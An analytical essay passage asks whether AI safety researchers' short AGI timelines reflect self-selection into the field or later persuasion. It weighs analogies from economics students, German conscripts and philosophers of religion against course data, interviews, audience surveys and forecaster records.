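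If the same pattern held in AI safety, the people whose timelines changed most would be those who took a course on AGI and then went into another career. Those who joined the field would mostly have agreed with the course before it started. A study that followed only entrants would make the field's arguments seem to have hardly changed anyone's views. Using course-takers who stayed out of the field as a comparison group would also be a problem, because their timelines would have changed too.

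Bauman and Rose may not have measured selfishness. The economist Steven Landsburg objected that a student who refuses to support a campaign for cheaper tuition may be thinking of the taxpayers who would have to fund it. In *Are economists selfish?*, a literature review on his site Stand-Up Economist, Bauman conceded that this was possible and that the donations did not prove economics students were more selfish. But he found Landsburg's explanation implausible because so many other studies had similar results.

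Landsburg's explanation would also change how we interpret the classes' effect on the other students. If an economics class persuaded them that subsidised tuition was bad policy, they stopped giving because they changed their minds about a question of fact, not because they cared less about other people. Donation records cannot show which happened. Similarly, a survey that finds earlier timelines after a course cannot show why they changed unless it also tests what people learned.

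### One semester in Massachusetts

The later study, *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* by Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), estimated the effect of a semester-long course in intermediate microeconomics. It measured how far students departed from pure self-interest and how selfish they expected others to be. According to Girardi, in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, the study included four such courses and students from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It found no significant effect on students' preferences or their views about policy. King's College London's *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (2024) gives the answer as mostly "no".

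The study's main weakness is its timing. Students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one, so if studying economics changes people in the first few weeks, the change would have happened before the study began. The study also covered only one semester, which is short compared with a degree or a career.

*The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which even brief exposure to the assumptions of standard economics made people behave more selfishly. This gives some reason to think that the first weeks of study matter. It is compatible with Girardi's result if the effect fades, or if intermediate students had already experienced it. The experiments that randomly assigned people a side also found quick changes, but they too did not show what happens over years.

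In 1993 it was reasonable to suspect that economics courses made students noticeably more selfish. When researchers later followed the same people from before their first lecture, they found that most of the difference in selfishness predated the training, and that the rest was hard to detect among those who specialised in economics. Better study designs are probably the main reason the conclusion changed, but the researchers also used different measures, including a prisoner's dilemma and a $3 donation to a lobby group.

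### German conscripts

Studies of national service have found both selection and later change in the same people. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes et al., 2012) used data on young German men who had to do public service but could choose between military and civilian service. Researchers had measured the men's personalities in high school, before they served, and the study followed them for six years (Medical Xpress, 2012).

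At school, the men who later chose the military already scored lower than those who chose civilian service on agreeableness (warmth and willingness to cooperate), neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and openness to new experience. After training, they were less agreeable than the men in civilian service even when the analysis allowed for the earlier differences, and the gap was still there five years later. Jackson called the changes small, but thought they could make a big difference to people's lives.

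The military attracted less agreeable men and then probably made them slightly less agreeable still, at least compared with their peers. The safety field could likewise attract people with short timelines and then shorten those timelines further, so evidence of strong selection would not rule out an effect of joining the field.

On the other traits, the soldiers and the comparison group changed in similar ways as they got older. The British Psychological Society quotes Jackson and colleagues as concluding that young adulthood may explain the maturity people often credit to military training. Without the comparison group, the changes that came with age would have looked like effects of the training.

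However, civilian service could also have changed the men, so the results cannot show whether the army made men less agreeable or civilian service made them more so. A study that compared safety researchers with engineers at, say, a car company would have the same problem. If the engineers work with colleagues who think AGI is hype, their jobs may be lengthening their timelines. The study would then measure the difference between the effects of the two careers, which would be larger than the effect of either one.

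The men were not assigned to a service at random, so some unmeasured difference may have led them both to choose the military and to change afterwards. Pacific Standard's *How the Military Can Change Personalities, Slightly* notes that the study covered only German men and that the researchers could not say which part of military life was responsible. Jackson thought the training was a more likely cause than combat.

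A newer study, *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland* by Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, shows how hard it is to keep people answering. It began with 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians and assessed them four times over 54 weeks. The number taking part fell from 1,632 to as few as 288, a loss of more than four-fifths. If 120 entrants to AI safety dropped out at that rate, about 21 would be left.

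### Philosophers of religion

Belief in God, unlike selfishness or agreeableness, is a belief about the subject that philosophers of religion study. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, surveyed 139 academic philosophers of religion, from graduate students to emeritus professors, and found that 61% were theists, nearly all Christian. De Cruz also lists three earlier surveys, in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

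For selection alone to produce differences that large, believers would have had to enter the specialism at roughly 9 to 20 times the rate of non-believers. In the invented pool of 10,000, people who expected AGI by 2035 entered the safety field at ten times the rate of everyone else. That assumption is not extreme if selection produced most of the theist majority.

The respondents' own accounts suggest that it did. When De Cruz asked why they had chosen the field, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience, and a third mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. Only 7% said they wanted to spread or defend their faith. Asked how their beliefs had changed, 17 said they had gone from belief to non-belief and 13 said they had gone the other way. These changes left four fewer believers among the respondents, so they cannot explain why the field has so many.

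If everyone who reported no such conversion kept the broad view they started with, about 91 respondents began as believers and 34 as atheists or agnostics. On that assumption, 19% of the believers lost their belief and 38% of the non-believers became believers. Non-believers therefore moved to the field's majority view at twice the rate that believers left it, even though the total number of believers fell.

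Either socialisation or good arguments for God would produce this pattern. The higher rate could also come from people leaving the field or never joining it, since an atheist who finds the arguments for God weak has little reason to spend a career on them and would not have been in the survey. The numbers are small, and many respondents described histories too complicated to fit either group. Still, AI safety could also have a stable average and a good deal of conversion towards it, and a survey that reported only the average would miss the conversion.

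The main weakness of De Cruz's study is that respondents described their earlier beliefs from memory, sometimes decades later. Some had also lost their faith as undergraduates, before starting a career in the field. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have lost or gained a belief in another job. Respondents volunteered through a mailing list and blogs. De Cruz also warns that philosophers like to see themselves as guided by reason and may play down other influences.

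De Cruz did not think self-selection by itself should make philosophers of religion less confident. A Christian who discovers that a religious upbringing led to their interest in the subject has no new reason to think Christians are bad at philosophy. De Cruz worried more that the field considers only a few options, mainly Christianity, a generic theism and atheism. Someone who has carefully chosen among three answers to a puzzle should become less confident after learning that there were thirty.

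That may be right for the individual philosopher, but it doesn't help an outsider decide how much weight to give the majority view. The 61% is poor evidence that God exists, because most of those people would probably have believed it anyway. De Cruz concedes that being surrounded by like-minded colleagues can create a false sense of consensus.

### Differences between these attitudes and a forecast

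In economics, about two-thirds of the difference was there early on, both in the Cornell games and in the Zurich donations. That doesn't justify applying the same share to AI safety and attributing about 11 of the 17 years between the Summit and LEAP to selection. The shares concern a different attitude in a different profession, and the Cornell students may already have had some training when they played.

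Forecasts can also change much faster than personality and values. The recruits were still less agreeable five years later, whereas AI researchers' forecast for machines that can do every task moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A personality score from high school remains a useful baseline for years, but a person's AGI forecast from 2020 is a poor guide to what they believed when they took a job in 2025, so frequent measurement matters more in studying timelines than it did in studying conscripts.

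Forecasts can also be right or wrong. A man who becomes less agreeable in the army has not made a mistake, and neither has a student who decides to keep the $3. If joining the safety field moves someone's forecast from 2045 to 2035, the new forecast may be more accurate, so the change would not by itself be a sign of bias. Short-range predictions offer a partial check on forecasters' accuracy, but philosophers of religion have no comparable check on their beliefs.

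The other large difference is that neither economics students nor conscripts have a salary or post that depends on being selfish or unkind. The absence of a clear training effect among economics majors is therefore little evidence about people whose funding depends on AGI being near. Philosophers of religion are a closer comparison, because they make a living from the subject and 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions. Some of those institutions were religious mostly in name, but at others a professor who stopped believing might have to think about finding another job.

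## What the existing data on AI safety show

Nobody appears to have published a study that measured people's timelines before and after they joined the safety field and compared them with similar people who stayed out. Fellowships and courses follow participants over time, but their evaluations record jobs rather than forecasts, and Thomas-Walters found no comparison group at any of the 17 programmes she checked. An informal poll of effective altruists gave a median year of 2035 for AGI, and a similar poll on the forum LessWrong gave 2030, but each was run only once and included only people who chose to answer.

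Some unpublished data may exist, since the organisers of Alignment Jams, short research hackathons, have said that they surveyed participants' attitudes to AI safety before and after the events, and have offered to share the anonymised answers privately. The published evidence mostly covers related subjects, such as career plans and estimates of risk, so inferring anything about timelines from it takes some care.

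### Career plans before a 2022 course

BlueDot received 450 applications for its 2022 course on AI alignment and offered places to 342 people. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. They later counted 123 participants who were working on it roughly full time, based on public profiles and a January 2024 survey.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety, and had tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

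About four-fifths of the people who entered the field after the course had wanted to enter it before the course began. That favours selection over the idea that courses mainly turn uninterested people into safety researchers. But the 85 could have held any timeline when they applied, and something must have given them the idea of safety work, perhaps a book that had shortened their timelines. Applicants also had a reason to exaggerate their interest, since BlueDot was deciding whom to accept. If some did, the course redirected more than 20 people.

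Judging how persuasive the course was also requires knowing how many people began it without plans to work on safety. If 40 of the 324 people not yet in the field had no such plans, the course redirected half of them, but if 200 had none, it redirected a tenth. The 108 applicants who got no offer would be an obvious comparison group for careers, but not for timelines, which the analysis did not cover.

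### Gates's conversations with 97 researchers

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked when they expected AGI, presented arguments that highly intelligent systems could be dangerous, and discussed their objections. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to two leading AI conferences, so most of them had not gone looking for a discussion of AI risk.

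Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive. Of these, 32% put it within 50 years, 40% between 50 and 200 years away, and 18% more than 200 years away, while 28% gave a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave several answers.

Some researchers seem to have revised their timelines as they talked. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and two said less than 50. Gates and a colleague checked four of these conversations and found that in each the estimate came after the person had said "never", which suggests they had changed their minds. Gates also had the impression that people who had never thought about AGI before were more likely to revise their answers.

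A conversation of this kind can apparently move people from "never" to "eventually", but it moved very few of them to dates that would be normal in the safety field. Only two of the 30 sceptics named a date within 50 years, which could be as late as 2070.

Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Those beliefs could have been about almost anything they had discussed, so the replies do not show whether their timelines had changed, or in which direction. AI also kept improving during those months, and there was no control group of researchers interviewed about something else.

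The interviews give weak evidence about the order in which people adopt these beliefs. Researchers who accepted the arguments about danger were very likely to believe that AGI would happen, but a fair number of those who expected AGI rejected the arguments. This is consistent with people usually coming to believe in AGI before they start to worry about it, as self-selection on timelines requires. But being persuaded of the danger could also lead someone to take AGI more seriously, and a single interview cannot show which belief came first.

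### An evening at Harvard

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), asked the same people the same question twice, though the question was about risk. The respondents were in the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

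About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. One person had never heard the arguments before, and the other 88 divided as follows.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
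|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The Harvard audience's answers were unusually high even before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The audience was 34 points above that average on arrival and 41 points above it at the end, so most of the gap came from who had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Selection does not explain all of the 34 points, however, because the researchers were not asked about unimpeded development and answered more than two years earlier.

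The study had no comparison group, but this matters less over an hour than over a year, because hardly any news about AI arrives in an hour. Other problems are more serious. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The forty people who answered only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who answered both. Kestin and Soares also did not report whether the change lasted into the following week.

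Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of people who barely knew them. If each exposure to the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, the well-informed should have started higher. The effect of a talk may fade, or the well-informed may have included people who had heard the arguments and rejected them. With only 89 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

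If timelines behave like these estimates of risk, most of the persuasion happens in a person's first few encounters with the field's arguments. Most entrants have those encounters long before their first day at work, so a study that began on that day would miss them.

Experts may be harder to persuade. Of the ten self-described experts at the talk, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

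None of these changes can safely be converted into a shift in timelines. Among the Summit's respondents, estimates of risk and timelines were only weakly correlated, so a person who becomes more afraid of AI may not expect it any sooner.

### Moving to the Bay Area

An observation in Nuño Sempere's essay on high estimates of AI risk points more directly to socialisation. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, the centre of both the AI industry and much of the safety field, often come to think AI is more dangerous, and suspected social pressure. If leading figures there treat short timelines and high risk estimates as the mark of a rational person, newcomers have a strong incentive to find the arguments convincing. Sempere added that separating people from their normal lives makes them more open to unusual beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true.

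If this is right, it is an entry effect. But Sempere didn't report how many people moved, how many changed their minds, or by how much. People who move across a continent to be near safety organisations have probably been growing more worried for months, like Tomas, the hypothetical programmer who changed his forecast before he applied for a job. They also make friends at AI companies and hear what the newest models can do, which is real evidence. A more informative case would be someone who moved for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's hospital job, and then joined the same social circle.

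Sempere's suspicion came partly from experience at a rationality camp for young people, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) organised until 2019. The essay quotes a co-founder who had left CFAR and wrote that its workshops had a largely hidden aim of making people scared about AI risk and possibly recruiting them to work on it. An instructor at the camp responded that it had since separated from CFAR and been trying to reduce such pressures. Sempere conceded that the essay was largely a reaction to an outlook from 2016 to 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

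The Bay Area observation is a good reason to look for socialisation, for instance by following people who have since moved away.

### Forecasters who changed their minds in both directions

If people in the field predicted short timelines only because they wanted AGI to be near, they should readily move their forecasts earlier and be very reluctant to move them later. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts, so readers can check this for a few very committed people.

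Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median forecast of about 2028 for AGI when the team published AI 2027 in April 2025. By late 2025, progress looked slower than in the scenario, and he had moved his forecast to around 2030. Eli Lifland had given a median of 2030 for AI that outperforms human coders, while the team's model gave December 2028. In mid-2026, he decided that his later date looked more accurate.

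The forecasts then became earlier again. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone on the team now thought this would probably happen during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress.

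The main cause was a report by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had therefore made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

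This record counts against the simplest version of motivated belief. Kokotajlo publicly moved to a later date months after putting 2027 in the title of a famous scenario. When he moved back to 2027, the reason he gave was evidence that outsiders can examine, published by METR, about the pace of work inside an AI company. If insiders' short timelines come from what they learn on the job, outsiders should shorten theirs when such evidence becomes public, and some did. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their timelines after the report, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. There were also many sceptics.

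But biased forecasters could still revise their forecasts in both directions, accepting good news about AI progress eagerly and bad news grudgingly. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting to the METR report, and thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. But Mowshowitz also thought people should have made many of these changes months earlier, when AI companies were already describing their rapid progress. If so, the forecasters had been too slow to accept evidence for early dates, which is the opposite of what a wish for early dates would produce.

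The team is also very small, and its members share a model and read one another's work, so their forecasts amount to little more than one independent observation. Nobody recorded a comparable series of forecasts from similar people outside the field.

### Whether new members explain the shortening

The field's timelines have become shorter since 2020, as the staff of 80,000 Hours acknowledged about their own in 2025. Growth alone could shorten the field's average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 members expect AGI in 2045 on average and that 300 people join them who expect it in 2035. The new average is

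(100 × 2045 + 300 × 2035) / 400 = 2037.5.

This change in the field's membership has moved its average date 7.5 years earlier. The shift equals the newcomers' share of the enlarged field (75%) multiplied by the difference between their average date and that of the existing members (ten years). The median can move further. If all the existing members named 2045 and all the newcomers named 2035, the median would move the full ten years once newcomers made up more than half of the field.

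The field has grown almost that fast. By one count, safety organisations had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Newcomers would have made up 64% of the field by 2025 if none of the original 400 had left, or more if some had. At 64%, a ten-year difference between the dates predicted by newcomers and by the original workers would move the field's average by 6.4 years.

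These totals are rough. A researcher at one academic centre objected that the count left out people who do safety work at organisations not labelled as safety organisations, and that it listed ten technical staff at the centre instead of about 18. A researcher at another institute thought the count was too high there, because perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed worked on the relevant risks. 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand full-time workers would imply a still higher share of newcomers if both counts used the same criteria for inclusion, but they probably do not.

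But growth makes the average expected date earlier only if newcomers expect AGI sooner than the people who joined before them. If every year's entrants come from the same pool at the same entry rates, they will have the same mix of expected dates as existing members, and the average will not change. The table applies the 2022 and 2025 headcounts to three invented cases.

| Case | Existing members, 2022 | The same people, 2025 | Newcomers, 2025 | Field's average, 2025 |
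|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers resemble existing members | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Newcomers expect AGI earlier | 2045 | 2045 | 2035 | about 2038.6 |
| Everyone comes to expect AGI earlier | 2045 | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |

In the second case, newcomers expect AGI earlier than their predecessors did either because selection became stronger or because timelines had already shortened among potential entrants. A larger field with more money and better-known employers probably attracts more people who simply want a good job, which would make selection weaker. Self-selection cannot explain shorter timelines among potential entrants, because the change happened before they entered the field. And if people outside the field were changing their minds, it would be strange if no one inside it did.

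Some people in AI safety have shortened their own timelines. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving reported doing so, as did many of the 80,000 Hours staff who had been there five years earlier. These are a few prominent examples, and people who have changed their minds have more reason to write about it than people who have not. Still, they make it hard to believe that the field's timelines shortened only because its membership changed. Changes in membership probably explain some of the shortening, but nobody can say how much without knowing when each member joined and what timeline they gave at the time.

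### People whose forecasts moved outside the field

Surveys of AI researchers in general provide the clearest evidence that timelines shortened without anyone entering safety work. Grace and colleagues found that the researchers' combined forecast for when machines will be able to do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The two surveys reached different people, so differences in who responded could also have contributed to the change here. The 2023 survey added four publication venues to the original two, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the others, so this does not explain the change. Turnover among AI researchers doesn't explain it either. If 30% of the 2023 respondents were new to the profession and the rest still expected these machines in 2060, the newcomers would have had to name 2017, six years before the survey, to bring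 the average down to 2047. This calculation is approximate because the combined date is not a simple average, but no plausible correction would make turnover account for the change.

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and public debate about AI risk grew much louder. It is hard to tell how much the researchers were responding to evidence about AI and how much to the change in mood. Their forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, with an average change of one year. These forecasts had less room to move, since researchers already expected most of the tasks within about a decade. Even so, one might expect a 13-year change in the date for *every* task to come with a larger change for the tasks on the list.

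The shift among AI researchers therefore shows that people can come to expect AGI much sooner without joining the safety field, but it does not show that they were right to. The shift also seems to have continued. The title of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, continues with the phrase "sooner than we thought".

How much of a safety researcher's change this outside movement would explain depends on whether the change is measured in years or proportions. A hypothetical researcher who expected AGI in 2045 when asked in 2022 and in 2035 when asked a year later moved her date by ten years, three fewer than the 13 years by which AI researchers moved theirs. But AI researchers' expected wait fell from 37 years to 24, a cut of about a third. The same cut would have reduced her 23-year wait to about 15 years and brought her to 2038, so by this measure she moved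 three years more than they did. The same answers therefore give an entry effect of three years in either direction.

Only one published study seems to have followed individual researchers' timelines over several years. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back in 2019 to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that could be matched with their earlier ones. The combined date these 49 gave for a 50% chance of machines that can do every task moved from 2062 to 2076.

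The wider profession's forecast hardly changed over the same three years, from 2058 in 2016 to 2060 in a new sample of AI researchers in 2019, although the question was worded slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues found that the 14-year change in the matched group was not statistically significant, probably because the group was so small.

That result shows how the choice of comparison group can mislead. If someone had compared people who entered the safety field between 2016 and 2019 with those 49 researchers, entrants who had not changed their minds would have appeared to shorten their timelines by 14 years.

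The Forecasting Research Institute has matched answers from a larger and more recent group, but they concern AI's effects, not the date of AGI. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

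Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change in membership cannot explain these increases. Individual estimates moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

The superforecasters, who did not need a background in AI to qualify, moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between them. This is what one would expect if evidence the experts already had was now reaching other careful forecasters. The general public moved by only 0.07, perhaps because most people do not follow AI closely enough to notice such evidence.

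LEAP's panelists, however, differ somewhat from ordinary outsiders because they had agreed to answer questions about AI every month. Regular forecasting may have led them to take AI more seriously. A panelist could also expect a larger impact by 2040 because companies were adopting AI faster, without changing their AGI date. The panel's AGI forecasts from 2026 will be more informative about timelines once the same people answer that question again.
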